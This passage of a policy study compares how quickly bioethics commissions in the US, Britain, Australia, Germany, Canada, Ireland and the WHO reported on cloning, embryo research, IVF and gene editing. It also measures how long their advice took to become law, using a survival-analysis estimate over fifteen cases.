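A more likely cause of the slow start is that the commission did not have to finish one subject first. Its statute gave it four years and several subjects, including informed consent, genetic testing and access to care, and it could add others. The staff did much of the intellectual work and ran several projects at once, while the commissioners supervised. The commission published ten reports and a summary in a little over three years, a rate much like the National Commission's. When a commission works on several questions at once, the time it takes to publish any one report overstates the work that went into it.

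Former members and staff of the slower commission complained about time roughly as often as those of the faster one. Gray's respondents named time as a negative influence 27 times across the President's Commission's reports and 25 times across the National Commission's. People apparently feel short of time whatever the schedule, so their complaints are poor evidence that a particular deadline was too tight.

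### Cloning in 105 days

In *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro*, written the day after the news of Dolly, Clinton (1997) asked for a review of the legal and ethical issues of cloning and for recommendations within ninety days. Shapiro delivered the report at the White House on 9 June, 105 days after the request and 15 days past the deadline.

NBAC had eighteen members, a small staff and an acting executive director who held a full-time job elsewhere in the government. It had planned to spend the year on the protection of research subjects and the use of genetic information, and had set up a subcommittee for each. The full commission met on cloning five times, once in March, once in April, twice in May and on 7 June, two days before it delivered its report. It commissioned eight papers, covering the science, the law, religious views, foreign legislation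 and whether earlier moratoria on research had worked. Twelve scientists, philosophers and theologians testified over two days in March. One member, Capron, had done this kind of work before.

The members recommended that Congress make it illegal for anyone, with public or private money, to try to create a child by cloning. The ban would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. They also asked for it to be drafted carefully so that it would not cover cloning animals, cells or DNA. Clinton sent Congress a draft bill based on the main recommendations the same day, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's page *National Bioethics Advisory Commission*. Congress did not pass the bill and has never banned cloning a person. Clinton had already stopped federal funding for such attempts within days of the news.

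### What the speed cost

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission said in its executive summary that its members had reached a consensus because cloning a child was not yet safe and would have exposed the fetus and child to unjustifiable risks. The members also listed objections unrelated to safety. A cloned child might have a weaker sense of individuality, parents might come to treat children as products, and cloning might encourage a form of eugenics. They weighed these objections against reproductive choice, freedom of research and possible medical advances. They found religious thinkers divided as well, with some holding that cloning a child could never be right and others that it might be in some circumstances.

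NBAC's members reached no common view on those questions and recommended further public debate. They could all agree on safety, whatever they thought about the rest, but the argument from safety loses its force if the technique improves. Warnock's secretariat had warned its committee against tying a limit to what scientists could currently do, as NBAC's recommendation did. The sunset clause was a sensible response, since the reason for the rule was temporary. It also meant that Congress would have had to take up the whole argument again within five years.

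NBAC also narrowed the question. Cloning a person begins with creating a cloned embryo, and scientists might want such embryos for research without ever placing one in a womb. NBAC set this research aside, reasoning that creating embryos for research raised no new issue when the method was cloning and that the law already restricted federal funding for it. People who believe embryos deserve protection would think this left out the main question, since a law that banned only the birth of a clone would let private laboratories create cloned embryos as long as they destroyed them.

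Cloning also put the commission's original agenda on hold for several months. In its annual report, the commission promised to publish a study of research on stored human tissue in 1998, but the study came out in 1999. The delay may have had other causes, including another urgent request from the president.

### Six months, and a divided council

The commissioners said they left so much open because they had limited time and strong differences of opinion. The next American body to take up cloning had more time and went further into the moral questions.

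President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001 and appointed Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, to chair it. Kass had written a paper on fetal viability for the National Commission and had testified to NBAC on cloning. The council first met in January 2002 and published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* about six months later, in July. All seventeen members who took a position agreed that cloning to produce a child was unsafe and morally unacceptable and that the government should ban it. This statement was stronger than NBAC's because it did not rest on safety alone.

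Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium on research using cloned embryos, and seven would have let the research go ahead under regulation. Some of the ten would have preferred a permanent ban, so even the majority position was a compromise. Ten out of seventeen only just meets the definition of a usable consensus.

The extra time may have helped the members agree on more than safety, but they were also different people, chosen by a different president. They still didn't agree on embryos. Kass had not aimed for agreement. Capron objects that a good report can explain the competing positions in full and still recommend whatever the members agree on. The council's unanimous vote on cloning a child suggests that he is right. Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, warns against exaggerating how much the council differed from other American commissions, because they shared much of their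 structure and function.

### Six days and ten months

Two requests that Clinton made to NBAC on 14 November 1998 are the clearest evidence that the question matters. That week Advanced Cell Technology had said that it had fused human cells with cow eggs whose nuclei it had removed, hoping to obtain human stem cells without using human eggs. Clinton asked the commission to consider this at its meeting the following week and to reply as soon as possible. He also asked for a thorough review of research on human stem cells.

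Shapiro replied on 20 November, six days after the request about fusing human cells with cow eggs. He wrote that nobody should try to create a child this way, and that there was not enough evidence to say whether the fused cell was an embryo. If it was, the familiar objections to embryo research applied, and if it wasn't, the work raised no wholly new ethical issue. The review of stem cell research took about ten months, until September 1999.

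The same commission, with the same chair and staff, took roughly fifty times as long to answer one question as the other. A conditional answer is quick to write because it leaves the disputed fact for someone else to establish. The commission told President Clinton that no immediate response was needed, which may have been all he wanted, but its answer gave Congress little to enact.

### What shortens the work

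| Question | Body | Time limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal research (1975) | National Commission | Nearly 5 months from the oath | 5½ months |
| Definition of death (1981) | President's Commission | None but its four-year term | About 18 months |
| Cloning a child (1997) | NBAC | 90 days | 105 days |
| Human–cow cells (1998) | NBAC | "As soon as possible" | 6 days |
| Stem cell research (1999) | NBAC | None set | About 10 months |
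| Cloning, for children and for research (2002) | President's Council | None set | About 6 months |

Having a commission already in place saves more time than anything else, nearly all of it in start-up. Clinton waited one day to put the cloning question to an existing commission, whereas more than two years passed between the Tuskegee revelations and the National Commission's first meeting. An existing commission does not necessarily deliberate faster, as NBAC's ten months on stem cells show.

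Commissions seem to report faster when they have a deadline, even if they miss it. The National Commission was three weeks late and NBAC fifteen days late, but both still took far less time than the President's Commission did on a less divisive subject. The exception is the President's Council, which finished in six months without a formal deadline, though treating cloning as its first major project may have had a similar effect.

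The effect of a deadline is hard to separate from that of a narrow question, because members who are short of time narrow the question themselves. NBAC confined itself to the birth of a cloned child, and the National Commission declined to discuss personhood. Six cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that a government that sets a short deadline will get an answer to part of its question, usually the part on which people already nearly agree.

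A government can keep a commission running, set a deadline and define its task narrowly. It has less control over whether the members will sign a recommendation while their deepest disagreement remains unresolved. Their willingness depends on who they are and what the chair asks of them. The National Commission's members were willing, except for Louisell on the central point, and he still voted with the others on much of the rest. A president who appoints a chair to explore a disagreement should not expect the commission to settle it quickly.

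## How often recommendations become rules, and how long that takes

American commissions took between six days and eighteen months to answer questions from presidents and Congress. Governments have varied far more in how they responded to commissions' reports. One parliament passed a statute three months after the report it was based on, another took nineteen years, and some reports led to nothing. Two studies have tried to measure how much of the American commissions' advice took effect, but neither recorded how long that took. The best evidence on timing therefore comes from individual cases in Australia, Europe and North America.

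### Twenty reports, judged a decade later

In the spring of 1993, Gray followed up the twenty main reports of the National Commission and the President's Commission, ten from each, which were then ten to eighteen years old.

Gray searched news, legal and medical databases to see how often judges, regulators, doctors and lawyers had cited each report. Gray also sent a questionnaire to former members and senior staff, asking which reports had had a critical impact on public policy, which had influenced thinking in bioethics, and which had been ignored. Six members and six staff replied from the National Commission. Fourteen people replied from the President's Commission, including only five of the eighteen members Gray had asked.

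| Verdict of former members and staff | National Commission | President's Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Clear success | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed or partial success | 3 | 5 |
| Failed or ignored | 3 | 4 |

The National Commission's four successes were the *Belmont Report* and the reports on fetuses, on children and on the local boards that review research. The President's Commission's one clear success was *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), on when doctors and families may stop treating a dying patient. Citation counts are consistent with these judgements. *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* accounted for more than 40 per cent of the medical-journal citations to the President's Commission's work, and judges cited it in 36 cases. Three National Commission reports had no citations in journals or law reviews. One of them, a study of future biomedical advances that the commission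 had largely handed to a contractor, is "barely coherent" according to Brian and Cook-Deegan.

These assessments come from 26 people judging their own work. Gray, who had been on the staff of one commission and advised the other for years, left his own views out of the tallies but concedes that the method was unlikely to bring out the harshest criticism. The legal databases began in 1981, after the National Commission's last report, so they don't cover the years when regulators used its work most. The two columns are also hard to compare, because many of the President's Commission's staff were academics, and Gray suspects that they judged their reports as scholarship.

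A report's reputation is also a poor guide to whether it led to a binding rule. *Protecting Human Subjects* (1981) recommended that every federal agency adopt the same regulations for research on people. Five respondents listed it among the reports that had been ignored, and scholars hardly mentioned it. Yet the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, cited it 37 times, more than any other report by either commission, and the government adopted the recommendation over the following decade. Gray thinks people forgot the report because the commission's members had agreed easily and the issue had no "ethical bite".

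Six of the twenty reports contributed to binding rules. The National Commission's reports on fetuses, children, prisoners and review boards contributed to federal regulations. The other two, from the President's Commission, contributed to the uniform research regulations and state laws on brain death. The count rises to seven if we include the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee on gene therapy that followed *Splicing Life*.

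Six out of twenty understates how often governments accept the rules that commissions propose, because many of the other reports did not propose one. *Making Health Care Decisions* recommended that doctors share decisions with their patients, which no agency could order. Most of the twenty reports were also about how research is conducted or care is delivered, and only a handful dealt with a contested technology.

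The recommendations most plainly refused were those in the report on people in mental institutions and in *Compensating for Research Injuries* (1982). The compensation report needed action from the health department, but researchers' organisations opposed it, few injuries had come to light, and nobody outside the commission pressed for it. Some of the commission's staff blamed the fact that the department had no legal duty to reply. The department did have to reply to the National Commission, though none of that commission's twelve respondents mentioned this as a reason for its success, perhaps because they took it for granted. But the department was under that duty when it let the rules on mental institutions lapse, so a duty to reply does not ensure that recommendations become rules.

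Gray also found that both commissions' early reports had the best chance of becoming policy. When a report comes out as the commission disbands, nobody is left to follow it up.

### Advice that never reached the statute book

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) sent the White House six reports with 120 recommendations before its charter expired in October 2001. *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, traced how the president, Congress, federal agencies, professional societies, foundations, other countries and international bodies responded to each report.

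The agencies responsible for much of the federally funded research on people, especially the NIH, had adopted several of the recommendations and issued research guidelines based on them, although no legislation had resulted.

It would be wrong to turn "several" out of 120 recommendations into a rate. They ranged from a national ban on cloning a child to details of how researchers should handle stored tissue, and one recommendation like the ban matters more than many like the tissue rules. The RAND study also came out less than two years after the commission closed, and some parliaments have taken far longer than that to legislate.

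A later letter from the co-chairs of a National Academies working group cites RAND's study, along with the Institute of Medicine's, as documenting the commissions' influence on state and federal law. The evidence on federal law must come mainly from the commissions of the 1970s and 1980s. But RAND's study does show that advice could still take effect where an agency had the authority to act alone. The NIH, for example, can make its guidelines a condition of its grants without a vote in Congress.

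### Victoria, the first to legislate

Australia had twelve of the world's first sixteen IVF births, according to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Conception* (1988). A Melbourne team achieved the first of those twelve in 1980. In 1982 the attorney general of Victoria, Melbourne's state, appointed the law professor Louis Waller to chair a committee on IVF. The committee led to the world's first IVF legislation, according to Mayes's *IVF and the Birth of Bioethics in Australia*.

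The committee issued an interim report in September 1982, a report on donated eggs and sperm in August 1983 and one on what should happen to embryos in August 1984. The state parliament passed the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act three months later, in November 1984. The Act confined IVF to approved hospitals and practitioners, limited who could have the treatment and required clinics to keep detailed records. Reporting in stages probably sped up the legislation, because the government could start work on the earlier subjects while the committee was still discussing embryos.

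The shortest time between report and statute in the record is three months, but this understates the delay because the Act's main provisions did not come into force until 1 July 1988, nearly four years after the final report. In the meantime, scientists learned to inject a single sperm into an egg, and the Act stood in the way of testing the technique. Parliament amended it in 1987 to allow limited experiments during the first 22 hours after fertilisation, and the amendment took effect on the same day as the Act's main provisions.

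Britain's regulator began work about seven years after the Warnock report. By that measure Victoria was three years quicker, although comparing when the two Acts passed makes the gap look like six years.

The early law did not last either. In 1995 Parliament replaced it with an Act that reserved treatment for women who were married or living with a man, and in 2000 a court held that Victoria could not enforce that restriction. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Reproduction & Adoption* (2003) describes the inconsistent rules that followed, under which a married woman had to be "unlikely to become pregnant" to qualify but a single woman had to be clinically infertile. The Commission doubted that a framework from the 1980s still suited the families of the 2000s.

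Doctors had a different complaint. *A short history of IVF* says restrictive legislation "cut short" a brief period of innovation in Melbourne. Supporters of embryo protection might reply that the law was meant to do this.

Not every other Australian state chose to move quickly. In South Australia a select committee of the upper house reported in April 1987, and a bill followed in September. In New South Wales the attorney general asked the state's law reform commission for advice in October 1983, and its report on IVF came out in 1988, when the state still had no comprehensive statute and relied on national guidelines for doctors. Eight opinion polls between 1981 and 1987 had found that most Australians approved of IVF for married couples using their own eggs and sperm, but opinion was mixed on more controversial uses. The commissioners concluded from this that they should not impose rules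 where the community had reached no clear consensus. Victoria, where Waller's committee had considered the same technique, did not wait for a consensus before making rules.

### The Lockhart Review

Australia's federal parliament passed two Acts on embryos and cloning in 2002. They banned every kind of human cloning and let researchers use spare IVF embryos under licence. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) explains that both Acts also required an independent review three years later. Because the law already set the date, the next commission didn't need a scandal or a birth to prompt it.

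The review committee, under the former judge John Lockhart, started work in June 2005 and reported on 19 December. It received 1,035 written submissions, heard 109 people in person and reached a consensus, according to Lockhart's covering letter in *Legislation Review Committee* (2005). According to the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* (2006), the review proposed keeping the ban on cloning a child and the national legislation on embryo research. It also proposed licensing scientists to create cloned embryos for research, which the 2002 law had made a crime.

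The cabinet turned this down. Stott Despoja and Webber (2006) write in *Additional comments* that ministers "summarily rejected" the findings behind closed doors. Both were senators with their own bill, so they were hardly neutral, but nobody disputes that the government declined to legislate.

Senators took up the report instead. Kay Patterson, a former health minister, brought a bill based on it, and Natasha Stott Despoja and Ruth Webber drafted another. On 14 September 2006 the Senate referred the matter to its Community Affairs Committee, which had six weeks to report. A majority of the committee backed Patterson's bill. An appendix, the committee's *Summary of Lockhart recommendations* (2006), lists each of Lockhart's proposals beside the clause that would carry it out, so senators who agreed with the Lockhart report could see exactly what to vote for.

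The House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 December 2006, just under a year after the report. Echo Education's *Should the Australian Parliament have approved therapeutic cloning?* (2007) collects the arguments from both sides. Three members of Lockhart's committee argued that the law should not force everybody to follow some people's belief that an embryo deserves as much protection as an adult. A campaigner against cloning answered that creating a human being to harvest its cells treats it purely as a means. The vote did not resolve that disagreement, but a second independent review in 2011 kept the basic structure of the legislation and made 33 recommendations for improving it, according to *Human cloning* (2011), a post on a legal blog.

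### Germany and Ireland

In 1984 West Germany's ministers of justice and research appointed a commission on IVF, genome analysis and gene therapy. Ernst Benda, a former president of the country's constitutional court, chaired it. The commission reported in November 1985, and the Embryo Protection Act became law in December 1990, five years later.

The Act was stricter than the Benda Commission had advised. The commission had left some room for embryo research that promised important medical knowledge, but the Act made it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than preserving it, and it created no licensing body. One reason was that the constitution let the federal parliament legislate on crime but did not yet give it a general power over reproductive medicine, which was a matter for the individual states.

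Britain's Act received royal assent a month before the German one became law, and the two countries' reports had come out sixteen months apart. Both countries took roughly the same time to reach opposite rules on research, which is a reason to doubt that permissive rules inherently take longer to agree on than bans.

Ireland was much slower. A commission on assisted human reproduction, set up by the government in 2000, recommended a regulator with statutory powers in 2005. The president signed the Health (Assisted Human Reproduction) Act nineteen years later, in July 2024. Until then, clinics worked under the medical profession's own guidelines. Other countries also lacked a statute. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction*, a survey of the 28 countries then in the European Union, relied on guidelines and general laws wherever it found a "legal vacuum".

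Abortion explains part of the Irish delay. From 1983 the constitution protected the right to life of the unborn, and it was unclear whether this covered frozen embryos. The commission had proposed that legal protection should begin only when an embryo was placed in the womb, and any minister who adopted that proposal would have reopened the divisive debate over abortion. But the Supreme Court held in 2009 that the clause did not cover frozen embryos, and voters removed the clause in 2018. The Act did not pass until 2024. For much of the delay, then, governments were free to legislate but had other priorities. They also enlarged the task by adding surrogacy arrangements abroad to the bill.

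After the Act passed, the state had to set up the new regulator before the licensing system could take effect. Victoria's experience suggests allowing some years for that.

### Canada's statute and its Supreme Court

Canada appointed a Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies in 1989, chaired by the geneticist Patricia Baird. In 1991 the government dismissed four commissioners who had gone to court over how Baird was running the inquiry. The rest completed their report, *Proceed with Care*, in November 1993. Its 293 recommendations included a national body to license clinics and criminal bans on practices such as paid surrogacy.

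In 1995 the government asked clinics to observe a voluntary moratorium on the most disputed practices. The bill it introduced the following year died when an election was called. Further drafts followed, and the Assisted Human Reproduction Act became law in March 2004, more than ten years after the report.

Quebec challenged the Act, arguing that the constitution makes health care a provincial matter. It objected to federal licensing of ordinary fertility treatment but not to outright bans, such as the one on human cloning. In December 2010 a divided Supreme Court agreed with most of Quebec's case and struck down much of the licensing system, leaving the bans in place. The federal agency that was to run the system closed in 2012.

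Under the definition of a binding rule, Canada adopted the bans in just over ten years and never durably adopted the national licensing. The case is also evidence against the idea that a law made slowly will be sound, because ten years of consultation and redrafting did not remove a constitutional weakness that a federal country almost certainly knew about. West Germany's parliament faced a similar limit on its powers and avoided the problem by passing only the prohibitions.

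### Embryo research in the United States

American commissions have repeatedly recommended public funding for embryo research, and Congress has forbidden it. Riley and Merrill (2005), in *Regulating Reproductive Genetics*, trace the dispute to 1979, when the health department's Ethics Advisory Board recommended that the government fund some of it. The department did not act on the advice, and for about fifteen years no administration tried to make the money available. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) lists research on embryos and fetuses among the questions that the country left unresolved in this period.

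The 1994 NIH panel again recommended funding embryo research, within limits. President Clinton rejected its most contested proposal within hours, and in 1996 Congress made the rest of its advice irrelevant by attaching an amendment to a spending bill that barred federal money for the research. Congress was still renewing the ban when Riley and Merrill wrote in 2005, and later Congresses have kept it.

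The United States had a binding rule seventeen years after the board's report and less than two years after the NIH panel's. On timing alone, the NIH panel would rank among the fastest commissions in the record, although Congress did the opposite of what the panel recommended. Any estimate of adoption time therefore has to separate rules that follow a commission's advice from rules that reject it.

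Because American rules on research mostly come attached to federal grants, the ban also left privately funded work with little oversight. The panels had wanted to confine research to an early stage of development, but without grants, that limit could not be made a condition of federal funding. Private and state money filled part of the gap. New Jersey opened a $50 million stem cell institute, and Harvard set out to raise $100 million. Fertility clinics had already escaped close supervision. A 1992 statute requires them to report their success rates, but it sets no penalty for not reporting and bars the agency in charge from supervising how doctors practise.

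In 1999 the health department ruled that the ban did not cover research on stem cells that others had already taken from embryos. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Arthur Caplan complained in *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that Bush had set policy on stem cells and cloning without paying any attention to the President's Council. On stem cells this is a little unfair, because Bush announced his policy three months before the order that created the council.

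Opponents of embryo research blame the panels. An essay for the Lozier Institute, which campaigns against abortion, was written by a former spokesperson for the Catholic bishops who testified before every such panel after 1980. It argues that at least five of seven federal bodies gave embryos and fetuses too little respect, and that their premises were so far from those of the administrations they advised that the advice was useless. The second point is partly right, as Clinton's swift rejection shows. But Congress imposed the ban, and a panel with different members might have written a report Congress preferred while leaving the country just as divided.

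Riley and Merrill similarly think a commission can inform a debate and sometimes influence a decision, but cannot create a political consensus where there is none. They also judge that American commissions have been better at delaying action than at prompting it.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child would pass the change on. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit human embryos in the laboratory. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to try to create a child this way until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

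In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. An international commission of scientific academies reported in 2020 that the technique was not ready for use, and a World Health Organization committee proposed a system of governance in 2021, but neither body could make rules. In 2025 several scientific societies asked for a ten-year halt, while new American companies were raising money to develop the technique.

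More than a decade after the first experiment, no worldwide agreement yet binds governments. This is the clearest unfinished case in the record, and it should count as a delay of at least eleven years.

Some individual countries, though, had rules on altering the human germ line before anyone could break them, because an earlier commission on IVF had led to a broad statute. The German Act of 1990 forbade it, and the Canadian Act of 2004 has a similar ban, which the Supreme Court left in place. British law allows clinics to place only embryos with unaltered DNA in a womb, with a narrow exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. In the United States, Congress used another spending bill in December 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial, without waiting for the National Academies committee. That ban lapses unless Congress regularly renews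 it.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Question | Report | Rule | Time from report to rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, Victoria | August 1984 | November 1984 | 3 months to pass, nearly 4 years to take effect | Replaced by a new Act in 1995 |
| Cloned embryos for research, Australia | December 2005 | December 2006 | Just under 1 year to pass | Review in 2011 kept its structure |
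| Embryo research, West Germany | November 1985 | December 1990 | 5 years | Stricter than the advice |
| Embryo research, Britain | July 1984 | November 1990 | 6¼ years | Limit still in force |
| Assisted reproduction, Canada | November 1993 | March 2004 | Over 10 years | Court struck down much of the licensing in 2010 |
| Assisted reproduction, Ireland | 2005 | July 2024 | 19 years | Regulator still to be set up when the Act passed |
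| Federal money for embryo research, United States | 1979 and 1994 | 1996 | 17 years and under 2 years | Rule contradicted the advice |

Recommendations become law faster when a bill is ready to pass. Lockhart's committee was revising existing statutes, so its proposals translated easily into amendments, while Ireland and Canada had to design a regulator from nothing. But a draft bill is not enough, as Congress never passed the one that President Clinton sent it after NBAC's cloning report.

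Clinton's bill lacked a sponsor who could assemble a majority. Riley and Merrill give this as the main reason Britain regulated reproductive technology and the United States did not. British ministers were committed to legislating and controlled enough of Parliament's time to pass a bill, while a president can only ask Congress to pass one. The sponsor need not be a minister, though. Lockhart's report succeeded against the cabinet's wishes because a senator was willing to sponsor it and enough members would vote for it. The reports that Gray's respondents remembered as failures generally had no such sponsor.

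Abortion politics slowed the Irish, British and American cases, and Caplan thought that political operatives saw appointments to American commissions solely in terms of abortion. But delay tends to last only as long as it suits whichever side can block a law. The National Commission's report on fetal research led to regulations quickly, even though the subject was closely tied to abortion. Congress had suspended the research until the commission reported, so scientists needed a rule to resume work, and opponents of abortion had been promised a say in it. Without a decision on federal funding for embryo research, there was no money, which suited the opponents. In Britain, embryo research stayed lawful in the meantime, so delay suited the scientists.

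In Canada, the obstacles were the scale of the scheme and the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces, so the link with abortion does not explain that case either.

The remaining factor is whether the rule needs a statute. The health department could regulate fetal research itself, and the NIH could act on some of NBAC's advice without asking Congress, just as British ministers can now approve some new techniques under powers Parliament has delegated to them. But agencies that can act without a new statute don't always act quickly. Federal agencies took about a decade to agree on the uniform regulations for research on people, even though the regulations needed no new statute and caused little argument.

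## An estimate from the historical record

Fifteen official reports on contested biomedical technologies have dates good enough to time most of the stages between a trigger and a binding rule. Thirteen come from the cases already described, and the other two are British. An expert group under the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, reported on stem cell research in 2000. In 2013 the fertility regulator advised ministers on mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to keep a woman from passing on a disease carried in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy.

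### Fifteen cases

A plus sign marks a wait that was still running in December 2026. "c." marks a figure based on a date with a year but no month, for which the calculation uses 1 July. The last three columns give the length of each stage in months.

| Case | Trigger | First meeting or request | Report | Binding rule | Start-up | Deliberation | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal research, US | Jul 1972 | Dec 1974 | May 1975 | Aug 1975 | 28 | 5½ | 3 |
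| IVF funding, US | Jul 1978 | Sep 1978 | May 1979 | None | 2 | 8 | 571+ |
| Definition of death, US | No single event | Jan 1980 | Jul 1981 | State by state | – | 18 | – |
| IVF, Victoria (Waller) | 1980 | 1982 | Aug 1984 | Nov 1984 | c. 24 | c. 25 | 3 |
| Embryo research, Britain (Warnock) | Feb 1982 | Oct 1982 | Jul 1984 | Nov 1990 | 8 | 21 | 75 |
| Embryo research, West Germany (Benda) | No single event | 1984 | Nov 1985 | Dec 1990 | – | c. 16 | 61 |
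| Assisted reproduction, Canada (Baird) | No single event | 1989 | Nov 1993 | Mar 2004 | – | c. 52 | 124 |
| Embryo research funding, US (NIH panel) | Jun 1993 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1994 | None | 7 | 8 | 387+ |
| Cloning a child, US | Feb 1997 | Feb 1997 | Jun 1997 | None | 0 | 3½ | 354+ |
| Stem cell research, US | Nov 1998 | Nov 1998 | Sep 1999 | None | 0 | 10 | 327+ |
| Stem cell research, Britain (Donaldson) | Nov 1998 | Jun 1999 | Aug 2000 | Jan 2001 | 7 | 14 | 5 |
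| Assisted reproduction, Ireland | No single event | 2000 | 2005 | Jul 2024 | – | c. 60 | c. 228 |
| Cloned embryos, Australia (Lockhart) | Review date set by law | Jun 2005 | Dec 2005 | Dec 2006 | – | 6 | 12 |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | Apr 2010 | Jan 2012 | Mar 2013 | Feb 2015 | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Heritable gene editing (WHO) | Nov 2018 | Mar 2019 | Jul 2021 | None | 4 | 28 | 65+ |

Many of the dates come from official documents. Those for fetal research come from the report of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and the notice in which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued its regulations. Ministers announced the Warnock inquiry on 23 July 1982 (Hansard 1982) and published its report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard 1984). Franklin dates the inquiry's first meeting to the autumn of 1982. The date of the cloning report comes from the Office of Science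 and Technology Policy. Dates for other American bodies come from two overviews, the President's Council on Bioethics' *Former Bioethics Commissions* and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993). Hammond-Browning cites the mitochondrial donation regulations of 2015.

Several entries involved a choice, such as which date to count from. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) traces its work to a 1977 grant application, which the board agreed to review in May 1978. In September, after the first IVF birth, the HEW secretary asked the board to consider human IVF in general. The table counts from September because the report answers that broader question. Counting from May would make the deliberation twelve months instead of eight.

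Adoption time is counted from the date of official advice, so for gene editing it starts with the WHO committee's 2021 report rather than the first experiment.

A rule counts as an adoption if it carries out most of what the body advised. Congress's 1996 ban on funding embryo research did the opposite of what two American bodies had recommended, so both of their reports count as unfinished. The American stem cell report is also unfinished. The commission recommended funding both research on the cells and their derivation from embryos. Presidents have allowed some funding for the research, but Congress still bars funding for the derivation. The German Act counts as an adoption because it enacted many of the bans the Benda Commission wanted, although it was stricter on research than the commission had advised. Readers who disagree can move a case to the other group and redo the arithmetic.

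### How long it takes to start and to report

Ten of the fifteen cases have a clear trigger. Their median start-up time is seven months, with a range of zero to 28. Both zeros are from the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which already had members when President Clinton wrote to it. An existing body does not guarantee a quick start, though. Britain's fertility regulator had been operating for almost twenty years when researchers showed that mitochondrial donation might be feasible, but ministers requested a scientific review first and took 21 months to ask the regulator to consult the public.

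The table includes only bodies that issued a report, fifteen in all. Their median deliberation time was 14 months, and half took between 8 and 25 months. The shortest deliberation took three and a half months and the longest about five years.

The six American reports took a median of eight months, and the other nine took a median of 21. Several American bodies faced a narrow question or an impatient president, while the Irish and Canadian commissions had to cover the whole field of assisted reproduction. Reporting faster didn't help the American bodies get rules adopted, and four of the five reports that still have no matching rule are American.

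For the ten cases with a clear trigger, the median time from trigger to report is just over two years. This is the most reliable number in the record because all ten waits have ended.

### Counting the cases that have not finished

Nine of the fifteen reports led to a binding rule on a known date. The median wait for those nine was 23 months, which may suggest that governments usually act on a commission's advice within two years.

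That figure is too low because the nine cases include only reports that have led to a rule. A report that did so after three months is counted, but one that has waited 47 years without result is left out, so the slower a government is, the less likely its delay is to affect the average. Until July 2024, the average would have left out Ireland's wait of nearly nineteen years. It would then have risen sharply on the day the president signed the Act, although governments had not become any slower.

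Entering the unfinished cases at their present length would also be wrong, because it would treat them all as having ended in December 2026. For the WHO report, we know only that the wait will be longer than 65 months.

The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a solution in 1958. Medical researchers use it in drug trials, where some patients are still alive when the trial ends. The method follows a group of cases forward in time from their reports. Each time a government adopts a rule, the share of cases still waiting falls by the proportion that have just finished:

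new share waiting = old share waiting × (1 − adoptions ÷ cases still waiting)

An unfinished case counts as still waiting for as long as anyone has observed it. After that, it leaves the group without reducing the estimated share still waiting.

The calculation uses fourteen cases. The report on the definition of death has no single date to enter, because American states adopted the definition one by one over many years.

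| Months after the report | What happens | Cases still waiting just before | Multiply by | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All fourteen reports are out | 14 | – | 100% |
| 3 | Rules on US fetal research and Victorian IVF | 14 | 12/14 | 86% |
| 5 | British stem cell regulations | 12 | 11/12 | 79% |
| 12 | Australian cloning amendments | 11 | 10/11 | 71% |
| 23 | British mitochondrial regulations | 10 | 9/10 | 64% |
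| 61 | German Act | 9 | 8/9 | 57% |
| 65 | WHO report leaves, unfinished | 8 | – | 57% |
| 75 | British Act | 7 | 6/7 | 49% |
| 124 | Canadian Act | 6 | 5/6 | 41% |
| 228 | Irish Act | 5 | 4/5 | 33% |

No rule has followed the WHO report, but it affects the later steps of the estimate because it left observation before 75 months. When Britain legislated on embryo research at 75 months, seven cases were under observation instead of eight, so the estimated share still without a rule fell by a seventh. The four cases left at the end are the American reports on IVF funding, embryo research, cloning and stem cells.

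By this estimate, a government has a 29 per cent chance of adopting a commission's main advice within one year of the report, 36 per cent within two years, 36 per cent within five and 51 per cent within ten. The median wait is six and a quarter years, more than three times the median for finished cases alone.

The figures for two and five years are the same because no government in the group acted between month 23 and month 61. This is partly an accident, since West Germany missed the five-year mark by a month and would have raised the five-year figure to 43 per cent. Still, the adoptions fall into two groups. Five came within two years, and four of those revised an existing scheme or regulations already in draft. The American department, for example, had published proposed rules on fetal research nine months before it received any advice. The other four took between five and nineteen years,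 and each was a country's first comprehensive law on the subject. By this estimate, a report with no rule after two years has only about a 24 per cent chance of getting one by year ten.

### What happens when the assumptions change

| Calculation | Cases | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 14 | 29% | 36% | 36% | 51% | 6¼ years |
| Finished cases only | 9 | 44% | 56% | 56% | 78% | 23 months |
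| Without Britain | 11 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 36% | 19 years |
| Without the United States | 9 | 33% | 44% | 44% | 70% | 5 years |
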